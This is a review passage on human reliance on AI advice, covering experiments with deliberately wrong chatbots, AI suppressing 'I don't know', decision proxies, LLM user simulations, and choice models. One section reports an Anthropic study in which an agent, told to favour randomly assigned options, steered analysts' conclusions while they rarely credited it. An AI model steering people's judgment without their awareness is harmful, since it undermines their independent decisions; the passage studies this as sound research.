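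Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

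People with access to a chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. They were also more confident overall than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

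People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. People who enjoyed effortful thinking used the chatbot less, but when they did use it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

These results do not show how much people thought before accepting an answer, because their accuracy would also rise and fall with the chatbot's if they considered its explanation carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, but people need some way of knowing that the system is better.

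### Counting both sets of results the same way

The two 80% figures measure different things. Berger and colleagues counted only people who disagreed with the wrong suggestion and so already had the right answer. Shaw and Nave counted everyone who consulted the chatbot, including people who would have given the same wrong answer without it. There must have been many such people, since more than half of the unaided answers were wrong and the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one.

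Shaw and Nave's accuracy figures allow a rough comparison. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 31.5%, so people lost about 31% of the right answers they would otherwise have given. When it was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%, so they corrected about 46% of the answers they would otherwise have got wrong. These percentages are much closer to Berger and colleagues' 20% and 34%, and they imply almost the same discrimination, about 0.40.

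But they include people who never opened the chat and so had no suggestion to reject. If those who opened it would have been about as accurate alone as everyone else, they gave up 59% of the answers they would have got right when the chatbot was wrong, and corrected 85% of those they would have got wrong when it was right. That implies a response bias of about −0.64, as strong as the bias in Berger and colleagues' data but towards accepting suggestions. If they would have solved only 35% of the puzzles alone, the bias would be almost the same, but their estimated discrimination would drop from about 0.8 to slightly below zero, so the discrimination estimate is much less secure.

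Part of the contradiction comes from the counting method, but people who chose to consult a chatbot do seem to have been much more willing to change their answers.

### Losing "I don't know"

People can also decline to decide, as when an unsure loan officer refers an application to a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

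The table shows the share of questions on which people declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
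| 2: on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Participants without AI declined less often in the second experiment, perhaps because the added request to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. With no money at stake, average confidence in that experiment was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

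Some participants must have given up right answers for wrong ones because of the AI. Across the last three experiments, participants who had no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the fourth experiment, where everyone in the AI groups saw the advice, accuracy fell from 27% to 7%, a loss of roughly three-quarters of the right answers.

Under the payment rule, a person should answer only if she thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. In the third experiment, the average participant with money at stake would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

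Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong so that following its advice could not be mistaken for sensible use of a reliable tool. But the participants did not know it was unreliable on these questions. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question and were often right on the others, so someone used to such models would have reason to expect a good answer. The experiments show that people did not notice when the answers were wrong. They do not show whether people would also stop saying "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right, or whether that would harm them.

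### Why people reject advice in some studies and follow it in others

Making people answer first probably explains only a small part of the gap, although someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. Shaw and Nave's participants and Marcoccia and colleagues' did not have to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. In six of Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people had already judged the case by themselves, though in two of these they did so at least two weeks earlier. However, people were also slow to adopt right advice in the other four datasets. The estimates for those four are less reliable, but Tejeda and colleagues' direct comparison also found little difference between answering first and seeing the AI's answer first.

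Effort may explain more of the puzzle results. Someone who already has an answer can keep it without further effort, whereas someone facing a puzzle can avoid the work by asking the chatbot. That would fit the finding that people who enjoy thinking consult it less. Effort cannot explain the film experiments, where "I don't know" was the easiest response. Participants in the first three of those designs had to click to get the advice, and when no money was at stake they did so for more than five of the six questions on average.

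Money makes people more careful. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later experiment by Shaw and Nave in which some of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. Rejection of wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. In Marcoccia and colleagues' fourth experiment, stakes of 10 cents raised accuracy with AI from 7% to 14%, while accuracy without AI stayed at 27%. The share of right answers lost to the AI's advice fell from about 74% to 48%, still more than twice the 20% in Berger and colleagues' data. Neither set of experiments tried larger sums, which might close more of the gap.

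The studies also use different kinds of AI. A classifier shows a label or a probability, while a chatbot writes fluent sentences and can argue. Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick told MIT Sloan that systems like GPT-4 try harder to persuade users who challenge them. But in four of the five film experiments, the AI's answers were fixed recordings, so it could not argue, and people gave up "I don't know" just as readily. Shaw told Dolan that showing people an AI-generated answer is not the same as letting them consult a live assistant. For the film questions, at least, it made little difference whether the answers were live or recorded, or whether people had asked for them.

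Fluent text alone may still be more persuasive than a label. The one chatbot dataset in Berger and colleagues' collection is weak evidence against this. Its participants were as reluctant to adopt correct advice as those in the other datasets, but ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong.

Differences in what people know and expect seem at least as important. In the film experiments, people without AI were right about a quarter of the time. Under the threshold rule, someone who thinks she has a 30% chance of being right and expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time should adopt its answer. She applies the rule correctly but overestimates the chatbot's accuracy. A dermatologist who has examined a lesion has much better grounds for keeping her own view. Overestimating the chatbot would also explain why feedback might help, since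 feedback shows people that the chatbot makes mistakes. None of these experiments varied people's knowledge, their expectations and the kind of AI together, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

### Decisions with no right answer

Signal detection needs a right answer to separate hits from false alarms, and much expert work has none. For example, an analyst may have to choose between two defensible statistical methods, and an AI agent may favour one of them.

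In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 study from Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

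The analysts made four analytical decisions on the way to a final recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives some of the options. For example, analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could compare farms' levels of output, after adjusting for other differences, or changes over time. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

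On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined that option, so without the agent's influence they would have picked it half the time on average. Setting *a* to 0.5 in the earlier formula for agreement gives 0.86 = 0.5 + 0.5 × *s*, so *s* is 0.72. This means that analysts who would otherwise have chosen differently went with the agent's option about 72% of the time. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people adopted only about 29% of the suggestions that contradicted them.

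Some of these analysts may have had no view until the agent offered one, but those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

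Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error in any single decision. In Huang and colleagues' model, checking is worthwhile only when it can uncover a mistake, and here there was none. The analysts also had good reason to value the agent's help. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it.

The small choices still added up. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned leanings predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's leaning on the recommendation itself mattered less. It shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 50. An agent may influence a conclusion more through the steps that lead to it than by arguing for it directly. If many teams used an agent with the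 same leanings, their independent analyses could agree merely because of those leanings.

The agent was instructed to argue for its side, so the 86% may not apply to an agent with only a mild preference. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Afterwards, the analysts could mostly recall their decisions correctly, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, asking people afterwards how they reached a decision is unlikely to reveal what they would have decided alone.

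## Learned stand-ins for the decision a person would make alone

Whether someone accepts an AI's suggestion depends heavily on what they would have decided alone. If the AI recommends refusing a loan, a loan officer who would have refused it anyway will almost certainly accept the recommendation, while one who would have approved it may well not. People cannot reliably report afterwards what they would have decided without the AI, so researchers have to estimate it.

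A decision proxy uses the facts of the case to estimate what a person would decide alone, and sometimes how confident she would be. Some proxies also make the decision for her.

### The average person's decision

The simplest stand-in predicts what people in general would decide. Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, built one for loan decisions as an input to their model of when people accept an AI's advice. In a pilot study, 211 people each reviewed 40 past loans, drawn from a set of 300, without any AI. For each loan, they saw seven facts, such as the interest rate and the applicant's income and credit score. They predicted whether the applicant would default and gave the probability that their prediction was right, from 50% to 100%.

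The researchers converted each answer into a probability of default. Someone who was 70% sure of a default counted as 0.7, and someone 80% sure of repayment counted as 0.2. They averaged the roughly 28 answers for each loan and treated the result as the decision and confidence of one average person. Then they trained a neural network to predict both from the seven facts. On data held back from training, the network matched the average person's decision 78.3% of the time, and its estimate of that person's confidence was off by 0.056 on average.

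These figures measure how well the network predicts an average, which may not match any individual. Suppose that 60% of people expect a loan to default, 40% expect repayment, and all are 80% confident. The average prediction is then a default with 56% confidence (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56). A network that reproduced this average perfectly would still get the decision wrong for 40% of the people and the confidence wrong for everyone. Averaging also pulls confidence towards 50%, which probably makes an error as small as 0.056 easier to achieve.

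In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used the network to estimate what 404 other people would have decided alone. These people judged different loans with an AI's help, and the network made the same estimate for everyone who saw a given loan.

A proxy's mistakes can badly distort estimates of reliance. Suppose a loan officer would disagree with the AI on 350 of 1,000 loans and adopts its answer on 30% of those. A researcher predicts her unaided decisions with a proxy that is right 78% of the time, whether or not she would agree with the AI. The proxy correctly marks 273 of the 350 as disagreements, but also wrongly marks 143 of the other 650. Her final decision matches the AI's on about 82 of the 273 and on all of the 143, because she already agreed with it on those, so she appears to adopt the AI's answer in 54% of disagreements instead of 30%.

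Wang and colleagues note that any past record of people deciding the same kind of case could replace the pilot study. The Chinese lender whose officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020 would have several years of such records.

### One person's rules

*Decoding AI's Nudge* describes a method that models how people differ in their unaided decisions. It treats each decision as a weighted sum of the facts of the case, and learns from many people's unaided decisions how the weights vary. To predict the decision of someone it has not yet observed, the method averages over all the plausible sets of weights. It then discards every set that is inconsistent with a decision the person makes. If a loan officer turns down an applicant with a high income and a poor credit score, for example, the remaining sets tend to give more weight to the credit score. Because inconsistent sets are discarded entirely,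 one careless decision can eliminate the weights that describe the officer best.

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built a separate proxy for each user. Participants used a person's age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 20 cases alone, and a program fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to the answers and turned it into if-then rules. The participant could then add, delete or change rules until they matched how she thought she had decided. The researchers had also tried letting people edit the tree itself, but seven of the ten said that a tree could not represent their reasoning well. One, for example, sometimes started from age and sometimes from education.

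In a test with 30 people, the automatic rules correctly predicted 77.5% of their decisions on 20 new cases. After people edited the rules, accuracy was 80.7%, an improvement that could be due to chance. A later group judged the same 20 cases without AI, and their answers matched those of the study's AI about 70% of the time. As a rough baseline, always guessing that a person would agree with the AI would therefore have done almost as well as the automatic rules.

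Ma and colleagues wanted to know where each person was likely to be right, because in a small preliminary study people's stated confidence had been unrelated to their accuracy. For each new case, their method finds the ten most similar past cases with known incomes, applies the person's rules to them and checks the answers. Her estimated chance of being right is the average, over the ten cases, of

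*w* × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if they are wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5,

where *w* = 2/(2 + *d*) and *d* is a measure of how different the past case is from the new one. If her rules get eight of the ten right and every *d* is 1, the estimate is 0.70. If every *d* is 2, it falls to 0.65, because less similar cases say less about this one. Even ten right answers out of ten would give only 0.83 when *d* is 1. The comparison may therefore favour the AI on unusual cases, since the method does not discount the AI's confidence in the same way.

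Across the 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately with actual accuracy, at 0.48. When only the person or only the AI was right, choosing whichever had the higher estimated chance of being right picked the correct one 76.4% of the time. Trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70% picked the correct one 66.7% of the time.

Of the 293 participants in the main test, 289 passed the attention checks. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right on 70% of the cases. Three groups used a version of the system that compared the person's estimated chance of being right with the AI's.

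| What participants saw | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's suggestion and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The suggestion and both estimated chances | 75.8% |
| The suggestion, but only after answering alone if the person's chance was higher | 76.7% |
| An explanation without the suggestion if the person's chance was higher | 75.4% |

Only the 76.7% result was reliably better than showing the AI's confidence, and the other two improvements were borderline. The gains came mainly from people accepting fewer wrong suggestions. About a quarter of those who saw the estimates said they ignored them, and one objected that the AI did not know her.

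The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the personal proxies, because no group received estimates for an average person or random estimates. Making people think for themselves on some cases might have helped even if the system had picked those cases badly.

### Working back from agreement

Without training a separate proxy, Tejeda and colleagues estimated how often people switch to an AI's answer. In their experiment with advice shown from the start, 60 people each classified 256 distorted photographs. They alternated between blocks of 48 images with the AI's help and blocks of 16 without it, starting with either kind, and saw the images in random order. Every image therefore had some unaided answers, typically from about 15 people.

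From these answers, the researchers estimated an ability for each person and a difficulty for each image. In their model, the log-odds that a person classifies an image correctly by herself are

*k* × ability − difficulty,

where *k* measures how sharply the image separates able people from less able ones. With *k* = 1, an ability of 1.4 and a difficulty of 1, the log-odds are 0.4, which is a probability of about 60%. The model makes this prediction even for images that the person saw only with the AI's help. It also estimates whether her confidence would have been low, medium or high.

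The probability *s* that she switches to the AI's answer when she disagrees with it follows from the agreement formula given earlier. If the AI is right and her chance of being right alone is *q*, she ends up with the AI's answer with probability *q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*. If *q* is 0.6 and people in her position give the AI's answer 80% of the time, *s* must be 0.5. Tejeda and colleagues estimated all these quantities together and let *s* vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the classifier.

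When the AI is wrong, the model also assumes that a person deciding alone is equally likely to choose any of the 15 wrong categories for an image. Someone with *q* = 0.6 would then give the AI's particular wrong answer by herself only 2.7% of the time, so the model attributes nearly all agreement with a wrong AI to switching. But a blurred dog looks more like a cat than an oven to both people and classifiers, so they may make the same mistake. If she would have made the AI's mistake by herself 20% of the time and switches in 30% of disagreements, the model would estimate her switching rate at 42%.

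To check the results, Tejeda and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 75 people answered before they saw the advice, so every switch was visible. Switching depended on confidence and on the classifier much as it did in the model's estimates, although the rates differed. This supports using the method when people identify everyday objects and get feedback after each image. The model does not describe how people's switching habits develop, and the researchers leave cases without prompt feedback to future work.

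The inferred switching rules were also fairly good. The researchers generated random rules and calculated how accurate people would have been under each. The average participant's rule beat 97% of the random ones for the weakest classifier, 87% for the middle one and 92% for the strongest. But random rules are easy to beat, because many have people switch when they are sure of their answer and keep it when they are not.

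### Language models posing as users

All of these methods require people to make some decisions without help. Researchers can avoid this by asking a language model to simulate the user. They usually check such simulations against an existing human study. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes several kinds of check, including whether effects have the same direction in people and models, and how closely the effect sizes correlate.

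Wang and Hu's *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (October 2026) applied a stricter test to Rel-A.I., an earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues. In Rel-A.I., 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and chose whether to rely on the finished answer or look the question up themselves. The questions covered mathematics, algebra, philosophy, religion and law. Wang and Hu gave the same questions to language models and compared the models' choices with the published human rates. The table shows how often the people and the models relied on the agent, averaged over the five subjects.

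| | Agent sounds certain | Agent sounds fairly sure | Agent sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35% | 22% | 0.3% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |

For Mistral Small and Qwen, Wang and Hu calculated the probability that each model would choose to rely. For Phi, they counted its choices over many runs.

Mistral Small had the lowest error of the four models tested by calculating probabilities. Across the 15 combinations of subject and wording, it missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Predicting 50% every time, roughly the overall human rate, would have missed by about 27. Yet its rates put the 15 combinations in nearly the same order as people's did, with a rank correlation of 0.84, so it would have passed a check based on direction or correlation alone. It got the order right mostly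 because both people and the model relied more on an agent that sounded certain. Changing the wording from unsure to certain raised people's reliance by 77 points, but Mistral Small's by only 32.

Differences between subjects such as mathematics and law were harder for the models to reproduce. Mistral Small's error on these differences was 8.3 points, while assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5 points if each choice were independent. When the agent sounded certain, people relied on it 7 points more often in mathematics than in law, but the gap was 53 points for Qwen2.5 72B.

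Asking the models to play different kinds of people did not reliably make them more accurate. When Phi took on personas with different habits of checking answers, its error on the reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, below even Mistral Small's, but its error on differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model even when it was new, so current models may do better. Wang and Hu's comparison also rests on a single human study that published only averages, so they could not test whether a model predicts what a particular person would do, as a decision proxy must.

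### Stand-ins with authority to decide

The proxies described so far only help researchers or designers understand a person's choice. A proxy can also make the choice, as when someone lets an AI agent book her flights. It then has to predict what she would want, and she needs some way to tell it her preferences.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared how well an AI predicts a person's choices from her earlier choices and from her written instructions. They asked 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times, and then to write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices, and another received her instructions. Both then predicted which lottery she would choose in 13 new pairs, and she also chose from those pairs herself. One lottery, picked at random from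 her own choices or the AI's, determined her bonus, so she had a reason to write good instructions.

The AI that had seen a person's past choices matched 74% of her new ones, compared with 71% for the AI that had read her written instructions and 65% for the AI with no information about her. The first two were right at least 95% of the time on pairs where one lottery was clearly better, so most of their errors came from the harder pairs. Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions, as long as the choices were not easy ones. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices matched 75%. This similar score suggests that the AI used the choices well, and that much of the remaining error came from people being hard to predict.

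The difficulty seems to lie in what people write. When Claude wrote a description of a person's preferences from her 13 choices, a copy that read only this description matched 73%. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones, and were much more likely to mention expected value.

People whose preferences were less regular had more trouble putting them into words. Someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, which should not reverse the preference under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. The experiment could detect up to four such inconsistencies per person. Each one lowered the match by about 4.1 points for the AI given instructions and 2.6 points for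 the AI given past choices. For people with no inconsistencies, the two AIs did about equally well.

Participants also had to pick which version of the AI would act for them. Among those for whom one version did better, 56% picked it, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most people (82%) picked a version that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistakes came from their expectations. They greatly overestimated the difference between the two. But the actual difference averaged less than half a choice out of 13, so for many people, luck probably decided which version scored higher.

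The results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, except when a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries. When Ellis and Huang gave each model both kinds of information, Claude's decision agreed with the instructions in 67% of these conflicting cases and GPT-5.4's in 49%. Someone who describes herself as more cautious than she is could therefore get different decisions depending on which model she uses.

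Ellis and Huang could check the AI's decisions against the choices people made themselves, which is impossible when the patient is unconscious. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, studied a prototype called ACPAgent, which uses GPT-4o to decide whether a person would want resuscitation. They cite evidence that human proxies, usually relatives, misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

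Fifteen people aged 40 or over told ACPAgent about their daily lives, their goals for medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they made their own decision before seeing ACPAgent's recommendation and its reasons.

Participants agreed with 65 of ACPAgent's 75 recommendations (87%), but in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite, so it matched only 56 of their original decisions (75%). The reasons it gave may have helped some people see what they really wanted, or may simply have persuaded them. Either way, people's approval of a proxy's decisions will tend to overstate how well it predicts what they would have decided alone.

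### When people have adapted to the AI

A proxy trained on unaided decisions describes how people decided at the time. The loan officer may since have learned from the AI's suggestions, or stopped checking incomes because she expects the AI to do it. Old records can still indicate what she would decide if she had never used the AI, but whether she accepts today's suggestion depends on what she would decide now if the AI were switched off.

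Suppose a person deciding alone used to agree with the AI in 60% of cases. She has since learned from it and would now agree in 75% of cases alone. She adopts its answer in 20% of the remaining cases, so her overall agreement is 80%. A researcher using a proxy fitted to her earlier decisions still believes that she would agree in only 60% of cases alone, and so concludes that she adopts the AI's answer in half of the rest. This estimate is too high because the researcher has counted what she learned from the AI as deference.

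Retraining the proxy on her recent decisions can cause the opposite error, because she made them after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose she has learned nothing, would still agree with the AI in 60% of cases on her own, and gives way in half of the rest. She again agrees with it in 80% of cases. A proxy retrained on these decisions would predict that she agrees in 80% of cases on her own, so she would appear to ignore the advice completely. Ma and colleagues used fixed rules for each person over 20 cases, and acknowledge that fixed rules would not be enough in long-term use.

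*Performative Prediction* (2020) named the general problem of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route that becomes congested once enough drivers take it because an app predicted it would be the fastest.

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, worked out what happens when a company repeatedly trains its AI on decisions that people made with the previous version. The next version improves if people's decisions are better than the AI's suggestions and deteriorates if they are worse. Quality stops changing when people's decisions are exactly as good as the suggestions. Suppose the AI's answers start at 80% of the best possible quality, and people always close half the gap between the AI's level and 92%. Their decisions then reach 86%, 89% and 90.5% in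 successive rounds, and level off at 92%.

A company that judges its AI by how closely it matches staff decisions cannot tell whether quality is rising or falling, because the AI can match staff closely in either case. It needs independent evidence of the right answer, such as a diagnosis confirmed by patient follow-up.

Sühr and colleagues tested people's part in this process with 1,408 participants. Each solved ten knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with suggestions from AIs of varying quality. People improved on the suggestions at many levels of quality, and bonuses for good answers made no detectable difference. The researchers calculated from these results that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. People sometimes submitted a worse solution than the AI's, even though they could easily compare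 the two. Loan officers can't make such a quick comparison, so their decisions might improve on an AI's suggestions less often.

A proxy that decides for someone can learn from itself in the same way. ACPAgent based each new recommendation on the previous round's responses, including whether the person had agreed with its last recommendation. When a recommendation had persuaded someone, the next one therefore drew partly on an opinion ACPAgent had helped to form.

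Collecting new unaided decisions from current users would help when existing records are out of date or already reflect the AI's influence. Tejeda and colleagues did this in their experiment by switching off the AI at regular intervals, which meant that participants classified a quarter of the images without help. A lender could withhold the AI's advice on a much smaller random share of applications, but it would then take longer to notice that its officers' unaided decisions had changed.

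## Models fitted to records of accepting and rejecting AI advice

Once researchers can estimate what a loan officer would decide alone, they can build a choice model of how she responds to an AI's recommendation. The model has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, which they set using records of real choices.

### Fitting and testing

Suppose a model gives the officer an 80% chance of accepting the AI's suggestion on one loan, 60% on another and 30% on a third. She accepts the first two and rejects the third. The model's likelihood is the probability it gave to this record, 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. A model that put every choice at 50% would have a likelihood of 0.125. Fitting a model means searching for the parameters that maximize its likelihood.

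Over thousands of choices this product becomes tiny, so researchers usually take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and drop the minus sign. This gives the average negative log-likelihood, and lower values mean a better fit. It is 0.36 for the three loans, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%.

A model with enough parameters can fit chance patterns in the data that won't recur. Researchers guard against this by fitting the model to some of the data and scoring it on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, fit the model to four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Holding out all of a person's choices tests whether the model can predict the choices of someone new, which is harder than predicting more choices by someone whose earlier choices it was fitted to.

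### Turning a difference in value into a probability

Most choice models reproduce people's gradual change around the delegation threshold with the softmax rule, which economists call the logit model. If accepting is worth *U*ₐ to the officer and rejecting is worth *U*ᵣ, she accepts with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*δ* × (*U*ₐ − *U*ᵣ))).

The parameter *δ* sets how sensitive she is to the difference in value between accepting and rejecting. If the difference is 0.5 in favour of accepting, she accepts 62% of the time when *δ* is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 4. When *δ* is zero she chooses at random, and when it is very large she follows the threshold rule almost exactly. The formula treats everything the researchers did not measure as noise, so the model cannot distinguish an officer who wavers from one who has good reasons that nobody recorded.

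### The two-part model

Wang and colleagues built a model of this kind for their loan experiment. The 404 participants each judged 40 loans and saw the AI's prediction and confidence from the start. The AI was a boosted-tree classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Given one applicant who defaulted and one who repaid, it rated the defaulter as riskier about 73% of the time. The researchers calibrated its confidence and told participants so. Participants earned 10 points for each right answer and lost points for each wrong one, 5 for 190 of them and 20 for the other 214. They got no feedback during the task on whether their answers were right.

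One part of the model assigns a value to each of the two actions, and the other part chooses between them. The inputs are the AI's confidence and a neural network's estimates, for each loan, of the average person's unaided decision and confidence.

The valuing part starts by merging the two opinions into one probability that the AI is right. Suppose the AI predicts a default with 70% confidence. If the officer also expects a default and is 60% sure, her own estimate that the AI is right is 60%. If she is 60% sure of repayment, it is 40%. Wang and colleagues tried four ways to merge such numbers:

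| Merging rule | AI 70% sure, officer agrees at 60% | AI 70% sure, officer disagrees at 60% | AI 90% sure, officer has no view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 65% | 55% | 70% |
| Average the log-odds | 65% | 56% | 75% |
| Multiply the odds (naive Bayes) | 78% | 61% | 90% |
| Shrink both towards 50%, then multiply the odds | 71% | 58% | 82% |

Multiplying the odds treats the two opinions as independent evidence, so two mild opinions on the same side produce a stronger one. The last rule, adjusted naive Bayes, discounts each opinion by raising its odds to a power *γ* between 0 and 1, here 0.7, before combining the two.

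The model then distorts the merged probability *p*, an idea from prospect theory, in which people respond to probabilities as though they were larger or smaller than they are. The distorted value is

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If *k* is 1, the probabilities don't change. A larger *k* moves them away from 0.5, and a smaller one moves them towards it. The fitted *k* was 1.99 for participants with the small penalty and 0.63 for those with the large one. A merged probability of 0.8 becomes about 0.94 with the small penalty and 0.71 with the large one.

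Call the distorted probability *b*, and let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one cost *L*. Accepting is then worth *b* − (1 − *b*)*L* and rejecting is worth (1 − *b*) − *bL*, so accepting is worth more by

(1 + *L*) × (2*b* − 1).

In a yes-or-no decision like this, the officer should accept whenever *b* is above 0.5, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty only widens the gap in expected payoff between accepting and rejecting.

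The choice part of the model applies the softmax rule to that gap and then adjusts for agreement. If the officer's own confidence is *c*, the log-odds that she accepts the advice rise by *A* × (*c* − 0.5) when she agrees with the AI and fall by the same amount when she disagrees. Suppose she is 80% sure, *A* is 4, and the softmax rule alone gives a 70% chance of accepting. The adjustment raises this to 89% if she agrees with the AI and lowers it to 41% if she disagrees. Her opinion counts twice, because it was already used to calculate the merged probability.

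### What the two-part model predicts

Wang and colleagues tested their models on people whose choices they had not used for fitting. They first tried versions that ignored the person's own judgment. The best of these assumed that people take the more valuable action except for a fixed share of mistakes. Since the AI's confidence was never below 50%, accepting was always the more valuable action, so the model predicted the same acceptance rate for every loan. All of these versions did worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its inputs were the facts of the loan and the AI's recommendation and confidence.

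Letting the person's own judgment influence the choosing part of the model improved the predictions. The best version combined adjusted naive Bayes with the agreement adjustment. It only matched logistic regression in average predictive accuracy, but its scores varied less across test groups.

The researchers also tested for habit by adding to the model a probability that a person repeats her last action regardless of its value, and the fitted probability was zero. The plant operators in Gao and Lee's data, by contrast, tended to leave the controls in one mode for an entire trial. An operator who does nothing stays in her current mode, whereas a participant judging loans has to make a new choice each time.

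The two-part model's advantage over logistic regression is that its parts can be interpreted. A designer can use it to estimate how acceptance would change if the AI displayed 60% instead of 80%, or if the user had been surer of her own view. It is less useful for predicting the effect of a new penalty, even though the formula includes the penalty, because the fitted parameters changed when the penalty did. For example, with *δ* at 1, no agreement adjustment and a merged probability of 0.8, the model predicts 93% acceptance at high stakes if it uses the *k* fitted at low stakes, but 77% if it uses the *k* fitted at high stakes.

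### Did higher stakes make people trust the AI less?

Wang and colleagues conclude that when more is at stake, people believe the AI less and rely more on their own judgment. Belief fell most when the AI was not very confident and the person was unsure. The extra weight people gave to whether the AI agreed with them was largest when they were confident.

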